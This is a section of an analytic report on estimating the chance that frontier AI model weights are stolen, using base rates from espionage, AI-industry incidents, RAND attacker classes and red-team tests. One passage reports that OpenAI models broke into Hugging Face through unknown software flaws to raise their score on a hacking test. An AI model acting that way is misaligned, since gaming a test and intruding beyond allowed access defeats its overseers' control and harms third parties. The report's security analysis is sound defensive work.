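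The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model hadn't reached "High" in biology or cybersecurity either.

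Training the model on cybersecurity achieved less. The researchers used 264 exercises in which the model had to break into a test system and find hidden text. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no version of the model succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

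These tests probably give a lower limit on what an attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they say that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its results. A thief could also keep the copy and apply better methods as they are developed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests like these necessary before publishing weights. It recommends covering many kinds of modification, from retraining to merging several models, and warns that current safeguards built into the weights typically fail across this range.

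More recently, Thinking Machines retrained its open-weight Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. Outside testers also looked for dangerous abilities before the release. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, but said that the balance of risk would change as its models approached the frontier.

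OpenAI and Thinking Machines judged their models partly by comparing them with open-weight models that people could already download. A leading closed model would often fail that comparison, since its lead over open-weight models is the reason to steal it, so the reassuring results for gpt-oss and Inkling don't carry over to closed models. A developer could apply the same method to a closed model just as easily. But test scores don't give the probability of harm, so the developer would still have to estimate who might try to use the model and how likely they were to succeed.

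### The cost of running the copy

A thief still has to pay for inference, the computing needed each time the model runs. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make stolen weights less valuable. Ord considers a future in which models improve mainly by using more computing power on each problem, while training stays at the level of GPT-4. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that falls about fourfold each year. Running the stolen model on the scale of a leading service would cost far more than that.

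Ord writes that developers could instead use the extra computing during training, for example to produce better material for the next model to learn from. The improvements would then end up in the weights, and a thief would get them too. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were gaining from extra computing while they worked on an answer, but that larger initial training runs were also still improving them.

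Inference costs reduce the risk of some harms more than others. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, ten million tokens cost $50. If a newer model used 100 times as much computing for the same amount of help, the price would be $5,000. That wouldn't stop a small group planning one biological attack, although the group would still need someone to host the model. The cost would matter much more to criminals who wanted to run millions of conversations with fraud victims.

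Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-resourced attacker could make them when searching publicly available code for vulnerabilities. A thief can make those attempts unmonitored on a private copy. A state has the most money for this, though perhaps not enough chips. In the Axios article, the head of an AI company says that China lacks the most advanced chips it would need to develop competitive models. A shortage would also limit its use of stolen models.

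### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model adds risk only while it can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. Once an open-weight model can do the same, attackers can download that model instead. The danger remains, but it no longer depends on the theft, so R_c rises to equal R_o.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is currently short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months, both on a general index of ability and on the length of tasks that models can complete.

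The gap is longer for cyberattacks. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. A stolen model can therefore look obsolete on an average over many abilities while it is still the best available tool for a particular attack.

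In the biological example, a public leak raises the yearly risk from 0.1% to 2%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. If the model leaks on its release day, an equivalent open-weight model appears 93 days later and harm builds up evenly, the leak adds only about 0.48 points. If whoever uses the copy also needs three months to set it up and plan an attack, almost none of those 93 days are left. The three-year table in the previous section assumes that a stolen copy remains equally dangerous. On these numbers, most of the added risk in the table's later years would disappear.

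There are two reasons not to subtract too much. The gap is counted from when a closed model becomes available, so someone who steals the model months before its release has it for those extra months too. An intruder who stays inside the developer's network can also steal each new model and never fall behind.

The gap may be so short partly because developers imitate closed models through distillation. In a September 2026 advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the NSA, the FBI and CISA wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the China-based companies' development strategy. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios had said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also accused several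 Chinese firms, including Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, of distillation.

A distilled model can score well on popular tests and still lack some of the original's abilities, so distillation probably narrows the gap less for rare and difficult skills than those scores suggest. A thief with the weights could distill the model much more effectively, because the developer could not ban the thief's account or limit the number of questions. A state could keep the stolen weights secret while its companies published open-weight models trained on the stolen model's answers, which would give the public some of its abilities without the weights leaking.

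Distilling a model through the developer's own service doesn't require stealing the weights, so any harm from the resulting models belongs in the closed risk, R_c. An estimate that omits this harm understates R_c and overstates the risk theft would add.

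## Estimating theft from past espionage and security breaches

The most direct way to estimate the theft probability, p, is to divide the number of past thefts by the number of lab-years in which they could have happened. A lab-year is one frontier developer observed for one year, so five developers observed for three years make 15 lab-years.

No theft of a leading closed model has been confirmed in 15 lab-years, but the probability of theft can't be zero, as dividing zero by 15 would imply. Even if each developer had a 5% chance of losing its weights every year, there would be a 46% chance of no thefts in 15 lab-years.

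### What zero thefts can show

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem in the 18th century. It starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that fit the record better. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the weighted average is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no thefts in 15 lab-years, the estimate is 1/17, or 5.9% a year. The rule has the same effect as adding two imaginary lab-years to the record, one with a theft and one without.

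With so few real lab-years, the imaginary theft strongly affects the estimate. Before any data come in, Laplace's rule puts the chance of theft at 50% a year, which is very high for a rare event. The Jeffreys estimate starts from an assumption that favours low rates. For events with a constant rate, it amounts to adding half a theft and no extra time. This gives 0.5/15, or 0.033 thefts per lab-year, which is a yearly probability of about 3.3%.

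The two estimates use the same data and differ because of their starting assumptions. The difference can matter, as in the earlier example with a closed risk of 0.1% and an open risk of 2%, where the break-even theft probability was 4.8%. Laplace's rule puts p above 4.8%, while the Jeffreys estimate puts it below.

An upper bound doesn't require a starting assumption. The chance of 15 lab-years without a theft is (1 − p)^15, which falls to 5% when p is 18%. If p were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 18% the 95% upper bound. A developer that used it in the formula as a best guess would probably overstate the risk. But the absence of any theft so far doesn't rule out a p of 15%.

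These calculations assume that the lab-years are independent and alike, but the same few intelligence services are interested in all the leading developers. If none of those services had seriously tried to steal a model until this year, five companies' clean records would share one cause, the lack of serious attempts, and would not show that the companies' security was good. The estimate also depends on which companies are counted. Counting ten developers instead of five would double the lab-years and halve the Jeffreys estimate, even if nobody had any interest in the extra five companies' models.

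### Thefts that never become public

A theft enters the count only if someone detects it and makes it public. If that happens with 30% of thefts, 15 lab-years provide as much information as 4.5 lab-years in which every theft became public. The upper bound is the theft rate λ at which the chance of seeing no thefts in that time, exp(−4.5λ), is 5%. That rate is 0.67 per lab-year, so the probability of at least one theft in a year is 1 − exp(−0.67), or about 49%.

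| Share of thefts that become public | Equivalent lab-years with full detection | Jeffreys estimate of p | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 3.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 6.4% | 33% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 10.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 28% | 86% |

In the table, each theft has a separate chance of being discovered, so a developer whose weights are stolen three times in a year has three chances to find out. If all thefts from a developer in one year are instead discovered together or missed together, the bound for a 30% chance of discovery rises from 49% to 60%.

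Suppose one person thinks p is 2% and another thinks it is 20%. If every theft became public, a clean record over 15 lab-years would be 21 times as likely under the lower figure, which is strong evidence for it. If only 30% of thefts became public, the clean record would be 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure, and if only 10% did, it would be 1.4 times as likely. The second person would then have little reason to change their mind.

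Which row of the table to use depends on the thief. The top row applies to public leaks, which people would notice within days. For secret theft by a state, a row closer to the bottom seems reasonable, since so few top-tier state attacks become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. It also mentions that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a figure the *Washington Post* made public two years later.

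An average probability of 30% can hide a large difference between kinds of thieves. Estimating a separate probability for each kind makes it possible to use the historical record for leaks and other evidence for the rest.

Delayed discovery weakens the evidence further, because advanced intruders often stay hidden for years. If a theft takes two years to become known, then among five developers observed for three years, only thefts from the first year would be known by now. That leaves five lab-years of evidence instead of 15, and the upper bound is 45% if every theft eventually becomes known, or 86% if only 30% do.

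Insiders can also go unnoticed for a long time. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, and a count of insider thefts at AI developers made between those dates would have missed his.

### What other stolen secrets suggest

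With so few recorded thefts of model weights, an analyst can take a base rate from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. No reference class matches model weights perfectly, so the analyst has to decide which similarities matter.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, resembles frontier AI in that a rival state badly wanted its secrets, and the *AI 2027* forecast uses its rate of leaks. At least four people at the project's Los Alamos laboratory passed information to the Soviet Union despite armed guards and censored mail: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. The laboratory had existed for less than three years when the war ended. A count of publicly known Soviet spies there would still have been zero at the start of 1949. Fuchs confessed in 1950, Hall's role became public only in the 1990s, and Seborer's became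 public in 2019.

This is only one project, and people remember it partly because the spying succeeded, so it doesn't show that a determined state will get a secret within a few years. The spies also carried ideas, sketches and measurements, some of them in their heads, and nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights. The case is better evidence about the theft of training techniques, or about the chance that a state recruits someone inside a laboratory, than about the chance that such a person gets a complete copy of the weights out.

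Hacking tools are more like weights, because they are files on an internal network that work for whoever has a copy. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), and in March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material on the CIA's tools. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. If we assume each agency had tools worth stealing for ten years, two losses in 20 agency-years give a rate of 10% a year per agency.

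That rate is probably too high for well-defended organisations in general, because it counts two agencies known to have lost their tools and leaves out others that may have kept theirs. It could also be too low, because it covers only published losses. An internal CIA review in 2017 concluded that if the stolen material had gone to a foreign state instead of being published, the agency might still not have known about the loss. Even after the agency learned of the theft, the review could only estimate the amount taken at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Several leading models would fit in 34 terabytes.

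In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property, and that the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google's position was close to that of a frontier developer today, a commercial company with capable engineers facing a foreign operation. The case also shows why thefts may come in clusters, since one campaign can hit many companies. It is less useful as a base rate because nobody has a full list of the companies the attackers tried, few of the other victims came forward, and Google rebuilt much of its security afterwards.

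We can estimate a success rate for a more recent campaign. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to do much of the work, attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and achieved "a handful of successful intrusions". If a handful is four, the success rate was 13%. This is a rate per target, but p is a rate per year, so we would also need to know how many such campaigns a developer faces each year and how many of the successful ones would copy the weights. If we guess that a developer faces ten campaigns a year and that one in 20 successful intrusions leads to the weights being copied, the 13% success rate would make p about 6%.

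Source code theft from technology companies is another natural comparison, because AI developers are the same kind of company and in some cases the same ones. RAND cites reports that the 2010 hackers could have altered source code at Google and that the criminal group Lapsus$ stole some from Microsoft in 2022. For the five largest US technology companies from 2010 to 2024, two cases in 75 company-years give a rate of 2.7% per company per year. This is a minimum, since it leaves out other known cases and unknown ones.

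Employees take trade secrets too. *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020) describes how Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, stole trade secrets from Google as he left for Uber. Estimates based on cases like this probably overstate the risk of weight theft. Source code fits on a laptop, and many engineers have copies because they need to read and change it every day, but they can do most of their work with a model without opening the weights file.

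Figures for economic espionage cover far more cases, but the rate depends heavily on which companies are counted as potential targets. California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* quotes the FBI's director as saying in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case "about every 10 hours", or about 876 a year. The United States has around six million companies with employees, which would put the annual risk at roughly one in 7,000 per company. But most of those companies are restaurants, builders and shops, which are unlikely targets. If all the cases concerned the 1,000 companies with the most valuable technology, there would be about 88 cases per 100 companies each year.

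Not every counterintelligence case involves a theft or even a company, so neither number is an estimate of p. The theft cases do give a sense of what an insider can take. According to the Department of Justice, an engineer named Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

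The reference classes that produce a usable rate put it between about 3% and 10% a year, close to the range from Laplace and Jeffreys. This agreement doesn't add much confidence, because every denominator involved a choice, and different choices would have changed the rate several-fold. The cases do indicate that p is unlikely to be a small fraction of 1% for a well-defended organisation with a secret that states want.

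### Incidents at AI companies

The closest cases come from the AI industry itself, including its suppliers and hosts.

| Date | Company | What the intruder or leaker got | Complete weights of a leading model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | No |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Discussions on a staff forum | No sign of it |
| March 2023 | Meta | The LLaMA language model | Yes, though Meta had already shared them with outside researchers |
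| January 2024 | Mistral | A model close to the best of its time | Arguably |
| By April 2026 | Mercor, a supplier | About four terabytes of data | No sign of it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a contractor | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | No |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Internal datasets and credentials | No sign of it |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, a host | Customers' data and incomplete models | No |

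Counting the LLaMA leak as one theft in 15 lab-years would raise the Jeffreys estimate from 3.3% to 9.5%. The researchers approved to receive the weights had agreed not to share them, but within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The best reason to exclude the leak is that leading developers don't give their most capable models to large numbers of outsiders. But it is directly relevant to developers that give copies to hosts, partners or government testers, because the weights could also leak from any of those recipients.

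A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to be an individual with no government ties. The breach became public only in 2024. The hacker does not appear to have obtained algorithms, training data or weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, worried that a state such as China could have got in the same way.

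The OpenAI case is more useful for estimating the detection rate than for counting thefts, because the developer knew about an intrusion and kept quiet for over a year. The theft of a model would be much harder to keep secret than the breach of a forum, since more people would have to respond to it, but a developer would also have more to lose by announcing it.

Linwei Ding's thefts at Google have the most complete public record of any of these cases. The Department of Justice says that he uploaded the stolen files to his personal Google Cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files described Google's chips, the software that lets them work together and the network hardware that connects them. The secrets that prosecutors listed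 did not include model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, however, the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret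 theft*).

A tally of AI espionage convictions would have gone from zero to one and back to zero within a year, although the facts about what Ding took did not change. Court records are therefore a poor basis for separating theft by states from theft by ambitious employees. It matters more for estimating p that an employee copied valuable files for almost a year and kept them for several months more. A weights file is far larger than 2,000 pages, so copying one the same way would probably have set off more alarms.

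The incidents of 2026 mostly began outside the leading developers. In April a group on an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found the model using details from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to train AI systems. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the group got in on the day the limited release began.

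The group could use the model but not copy it, so this was not a weight theft, and Anthropic could cut off the access once it found out. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the breach at Mercor to Lapsus$, which got in through a compromised open-source tool, and puts the stolen data at about four terabytes. That is roughly the size of a leading model's weights. Criminals can evidently get that much data out of a company, at least one that doesn't limit how fast data can leave.

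OpenAI's own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company announced on 16 July (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were looking for information that would raise their score on a test of hacking ability, and they used previously unknown software flaws to get it, according to TechCentral.ie. It would be odd to count the incident as an attempted theft, since the models had no use for anyone's weights, but it is still relevant to estimating theft because it shows that an intruder could get into a company that stores a great many models.

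The three serious security failures at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's contractor allow another rough estimate. If they had occurred within the same 15 lab-years, the rate would be 0.2 failures per lab-year. None of the three led to the theft of a closed model, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next failure will. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance of theft per lab-year.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the starting assumption because there are only three cases. But serious failures are more common than thefts, so the estimate can improve within a year or two, while a direct count of thefts might stay at zero for much longer. The method would work better if developers had to report all serious failures, including those that harmed no customer.

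### Whether the past rate still applies

All of these estimates assume that next year will be like the past, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) argues that attackers have more incentive to steal weights as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop. In 2023, a spy agency could have stolen a model that wrote passable emails and computer code. By December 2026, the NSA was warning that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. An agency that wants to read other countries' secrets now has a much stronger reason to want the models behind those discoveries.

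Distillation may have reduced theft so far. The six China-based firms named in the September advisory that eSecurity Planet covered could train their own models on the answers of American models without breaking into a data centre. If developers get better at blocking distillation, some of those who rely on it may turn to theft. Distillation has always been a poor substitute for theft when an intelligence service wants the rarest and most dangerous abilities, or wants to use a model without the developer seeing its questions.

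OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to protect themselves against foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). People who have run espionage operations should know where to look for them. Even so, RAND's reviews, made public in December, put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, so the companies could be somewhat better protected than the reviews suggest. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official cited by Mehta, said that real improvement would require isolating systems and restricting what employees can access. Both measures would slow down research, which gives competing companies a reason to delay them.

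Better security should also raise the share of thefts that developers detect, though attackers are improving too. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports Google's warning that AI is helping intruders stay hidden.

The calculation can also account for a changing theft rate. If the rate doubles every year, the most recent of the three years had half of next year's rate, the one before it a quarter, and the earliest an eighth. For five developers, the record is then equivalent to 5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or about 4.4 lab-years at next year's rate. The Jeffreys estimate for next year rises from 3.3% to 10.8% and the upper bound from 18% to 50%, almost the same as if only 30% of thefts became public. If security has improved so fast that the rate halves every year, the record is equivalent to 70 lab-years, the Jeffreys estimate falls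 to 0.7%, and the upper bound falls to 4.2%.

Assuming that the rate of theft doubles every year may be too pessimistic, but the rate seems more likely to be rising than falling. The models have become far more valuable since 2023, while the leading developers apparently still fall short of the security level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. An estimate of 3.3% is therefore probably too low for a leading developer in 2027, though it is hard to say from the record by how much. If the rate doubles yearly and only 30% of thefts become public, the 15 lab-years of data count as only 1.3, the Jeffreys estimate is 32% and the upper bound is 90%. With so little data, most of that 32% comes from the half a theft that the method adds at the start.

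## Estimating theft from attack analysis and red-team tests

Past thefts are too rare to determine the theft probability, p, so an analyst can also estimate it from who might try to steal the weights, how often they would try, and how likely each attempt is to succeed. These inputs are hard to estimate too, but a developer can test some of them.

### Adding up the attempts

The weights are safe only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the chances that each one fails, so:

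p = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Here q₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, q₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. The next table applies this to a made-up year in which RAND's three highest classes of attacker attack one developer.

| Attackers | Attempts in the year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | 4 | 1% | 96.1% |
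| OC4: standard state operations | 2 | 5% | 90.3% |
| OC5: a top-priority state operation | 30% chance of one | 50% | 85% |
| All attackers | | | 73.7% |

The chance of at least one theft, p, is 26%. Without the OC5 row it would be 13%, so about half of p comes from an OC5 attempt, which has a 30% chance of happening. If that chance were 60%, p would be 39%. Doubling the success rate of the OC3 attempts instead would raise p only to 29%.

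The rows also separate thieves by type, because different thieves use a stolen copy differently. In this example, criminals or insiders steal the weights in 3.9% of years, and only a state steals them in another 22.4%. The earlier example of a biological attack had a closed risk of 0.1% and an open risk of 1% after a criminal theft or 0.3% after a secret theft by a state. These values give a total risk of 0.18%. Treating every theft as a public leak, with an open risk of 2%, would give 0.60%.

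This method also requires an estimate of the number of attempts. A developer can count the attacks it detects, but it doesn't know how many it missed, and most of those it detected probably weren't attempts to steal the weights. For states, the number of operations they can carry out gives a rough guide. RAND estimates that each top cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so three such powers could carry out more than 300. If they aimed one in 100 of these at a particular developer, it would face at least three a year.

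For insiders, it's easier to count people than attempts. If 50 employees can reach the weights, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking them in a given year, the chance of an insider theft that year is 4.9%. Limiting access to ten people reduces it to 1%.

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the developer's security, but the security levels don't translate into percentages. An SL3 system is defined as one that can "likely" stop OC3 attackers. If "likely" means a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, four attempts a year give a 34% chance of theft, so the 1% in the table is based on much better protection than the definition requires. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much further behind.

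The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 5% for an OC4 attempt comes from a 10% chance that the developer has a serious hole in its defences, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of success if the hole exists but no chance otherwise. Two attempts then give a 7.5% chance of theft, close to the 9.75% for independent attempts. But ten attempts give only about 10%, compared with 40% if they were independent. Whether the 5% reflects chance in each attempt or uncertainty about the defences therefore matters more when an analyst expects more attempts.

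### What RAND's feasibility scores measure

RAND's 2024 analysis of how someone might steal weights lists 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights, but its criteria for including them don't cover how often they succeed. The methods fall into nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen credentials to suppliers, physical break-ins and human spies. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that it had happened in secret.

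Each method has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. According to RAND, a score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Going through a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
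| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For OC5 attackers, 20 of the 38 methods score 5. For OC3 attackers, only two do.

Putting these percentages straight into the formula doesn't give the chance of a theft. Three methods score 3 for amateurs, which is a chance of about 50% each, so an amateur who tried all three would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But the scores assume a target at about SL1, the level that should stop amateurs.

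The experts considered only a single operation against an average technology company with widely available security. They added a particular defence only where the method was meant to defeat it. A leading developer should be harder to attack, so the scores are too high for many methods.

An attack also counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A theft that takes four steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works 41% of the time. If better defences cut the chance of success at each step to 30%, it works less than 1% of the time.

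Each score describes the attacker in the class who is best at that method. In OC3, this could be a criminal syndicate for one method and a senior researcher for another, and few real attackers would have the strengths of both. The scores also account for an attacker's willingness to go ahead, which the formula already covers in the number of attempts.

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level, a purpose that suits them better. If a method scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the level meant to stop that class had to include defences against that method.

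The scores are also less precise than 20-point bands suggest. RAND asked its experts for estimates, showed them draft scores to correct, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. Some gave ranges or described their opinions in words, so RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion instead of an average.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that nobody knows much about attacks specific to AI systems. Their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human spies, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Taken literally, the first view implies that an OC5 attempt has a near-zero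 chance of success, which makes p 13% in the worked example, and the second implies a chance near 100%, which makes p 39%.

Some analysts instead measure security by the cost of an attack, using, for example, the price of a security flaw in a popular browser. RAND warns that this can mislead when the attacker is a state, because a state that has already built its tools and networks pays far less for one more operation than the full price suggests. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A developer would be harder to protect if its own government was willing to use its powers at home.

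### What red-team tests add

In a red-team test, a developer authorises skilled attackers to try to break in. The results are direct evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it takes many tests to show that the chance is low. If the attackers fail in all ten of ten tests, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is still 26%, using the same calculation as for years without a theft. At that rate, four real attempts a year would give a 70% chance of at least one theft in the year.

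A developer would need 59 tests without a success to lower the upper bound to the 5% in the example's OC4 row, and 299 to lower it to the 1% in the OC3 row.

A developer can learn more from each test by recording how far the testers got. Suppose they enter the network in six tests out of ten, reach the research systems in three of those six, and never reach the weights. Laplace's rule, from the previous section, gives 58% for the first stage, 50% for the second and 20% for the third. Multiplying these gives a 5.8% chance of theft per attempt. If the testers had never entered the network, all ten tests would still have failed to reach the weights, but the rule would give 8.3% for the first stage and 50% for each of the two untested stages, or 2.1% overall.

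A test in which the testers break in is harder to use for an estimate, because the developer will fix the weaknesses they exploited. The measured success rate no longer applies after the fix, and the new rate is unknown until someone tests again.

The results also apply only to attackers like the testers. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by the security firm mnemonic, points out that red teams have time limits and ethical constraints that real attackers don't. They also sometimes get controlled help, called a leg-up, to keep a test on schedule. A test can therefore overstate an organisation's security because of the limits or understate it because of the help. A commercial team of ten working for a few months resembles an OC3 syndicate, so its results belong in that row of the table. No company can hire 1,000 specialists for several years to imitate an OC5 operation. Thiergart suggests that the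 US intelligence community could test AI developers, which would bring the testers' abilities closer to a state's.

Governments and financial regulators have years of experience with such tests, but success rates are hard to find. *TIBER-EU* (2025), the European Central Bank's guidance on testing banks and other financial institutions, requires each report to list the targets that the testers reached and missed, and the attack paths that worked and failed. An analyst could use this information for the stage-by-stage calculation, but it is in separate reports on individual institutions.

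According to *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019), the US Defense Department's test office found in fiscal 2018 that red teams were having more trouble breaking into the department's networks. The office added that the defences were not improving faster than potential adversaries were. MeriTalk reported the same finding and mentioned 50 cybersecurity tests and nearly 70 other events, but did not say in how many of them the red teams succeeded.

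An older report from that office comes closer to giving a rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in each of 16 exercises, at least one mission was at high risk from even the least experienced attackers. This doesn't mean that every attack would succeed.

Other government tests had clearer and more alarming results. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office described a two-person team that got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Airport checkpoints have little in common with a data centre, and the worst results are the most likely to make the news. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that attacks on untested defences would rarely succeed.

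AI developers publish very little evidence of this kind. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists penetration testing and red-teaming among the important controls for securing frontier AI, but gives no results. It is testimony to the US Congress by the head of an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The December 2026 press reports on security at OpenAI and Anthropic gave a security level but no success rate for attacks. A developer could publish how many tests it ran, how long the testers had, what help they got and how far they reached, without revealing their methods. Outsiders could then estimate at least the OC3 row.

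### Thieves who choose where and when

Unlike an earthquake, a thief looks for the weakest target, and some risk analysts think this undermines the whole calculation. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The formula has the same three factors as Sandia's equation for physical sites. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, developed the objection with a series of small examples.

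In one of them, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects the defenders to prepare for the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too hard, chooses the third. The attacks that the experts called most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the experts' judgement of which attack would work best and choose the top-ranked one, so the experts' prediction would come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

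If a thief waits for good conditions, the success rate similarly depends on how long the thief will wait as well as on the defences. A spy with a foothold in a developer's network might do nothing for a year and then act during a rushed product launch. Red-team tests on dates chosen in advance would not reproduce that timing.

Attackers may also research whether an attack would work before choosing it, which can change the best defence. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, so a defender using a simple analysis would expect B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. This raises their overall chance of success from 60% to 72%. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while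 splitting the budget saves 576,000.

The same problem affects averages over red-team tests. If nine of the ten routes to a developer's weights are closed and the tenth works 60% of the time, testers who pick a route at random succeed 6% of the time, while a thief who scouts first and finds the open route succeeds 60% of the time.

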